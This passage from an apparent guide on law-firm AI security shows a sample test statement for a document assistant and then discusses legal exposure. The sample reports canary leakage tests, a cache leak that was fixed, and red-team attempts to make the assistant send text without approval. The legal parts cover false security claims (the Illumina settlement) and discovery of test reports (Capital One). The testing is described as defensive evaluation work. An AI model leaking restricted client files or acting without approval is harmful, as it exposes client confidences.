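> This statement covers version 4.2 of the document assistant as we configured it on 1 October 2026, with web search and email switched on and memory switched off. It expires on 1 October 2027, or as soon as we add a tool, widen permissions, add memory or change the model. An outside tester checked all 5 million pairings of lawyer and file and found no wrong permissions. The tester then asked 30,000 different questions aimed at canaries in files the user could not open, and no canary appeared in a prompt or an answer. For questions like these,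 the result supports a leakage rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. In an earlier run in August, one canary leaked through a cache. The builder fixed the fault before the second run, which used new questions. Testers also attacked the assistant for 15 working days and could not make it send text without approval, but this does not give the probability that a future attack will fail. An auditor inspected the model provider's storage in September and found no retained prompts. We have not tested whether copies exist elsewhere. We are reporting test results and do not claim that the assistant or our firm complies with any law, or that no leak will occur.

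A full statement would also report the other three tests and name the tester. Its stated limits make it less impressive as advertising but easier to defend.

### When a claim of conformance is false

If the firm switched to a new model in December and left the statement on its website, clients would believe the results still applied. A client could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, depending on what the firm had promised. The FTC can also act against deceptive business claims without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

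A false claim about security can be expensive even if nothing leaks. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for US government money. The allegations covered sales to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025). The government accused Illumina of selling machines with security weaknesses and falsely certifying that it followed ISO and NIST standards. Crowell & Moring's *Hardening Software Security* notes that the government considered the claims false whether or not a breach had occurred. Because Illumina settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

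The Act would affect the law firm only if the firm's claims involved federal money, but the case suggests some precautions for any firm. A firm should claim only what it has evidence for and attribute the rest. "The builder reports that it passed these tests" remains accurate even if the builder's results turn out to be wrong, although the firm should withdraw the statement once it learns of the error. One person should be responsible for withdrawing it after any of the four changes.

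### When an opponent demands the test reports

If the memo leaked and the manufacturer sued, its lawyers would probably ask for every test report. The firm might want to withhold the reports under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020) suggests that this argument would usually fail.

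Capital One, a US bank, had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate any security incident. The bank signed the latest version in January 2019. After confirming a data breach that July, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise, and the three signed a new agreement. Mandiant would do the same kind of work on the same payment terms, but under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise in September. The report later went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

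Customers who were suing over the breach demanded the report. The court applied a two-part test. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which it clearly was. Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation, and it could not. The earlier contract already called for the same services, and the bank had paid for them as a "business critical" expense. The report's wide distribution also suggested that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. The court made Capital One give the report to the customers' lawyers, under an order restricting its use.

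The law firm's routine tests would have an even weaker claim to protection, because the firm would run them every year whether or not anyone was likely to sue. Sending the reports through a lawyer would not change that. After a leak, the firm could commission a separate investigation to help its lawyers prepare a defence. Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on contract, but the court replied that companies could use different investigators, teams or scopes of work.

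The risk of disclosure gives firms a reason to test less or write vague reports, but a firm that did so might lose its best evidence of reasonable care. A report that a canary leaked on 3 August and that the builder fixed the cause by 9 August would probably help the firm. A report of the same leak would be very damaging if nobody had acted on it, so the firm should record what it did about every failure.

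Test reports should also contain only canaries, never text from real files. Otherwise, if the manufacturer sued and obtained the reports, its lawyers might find the rival's secrets in them.
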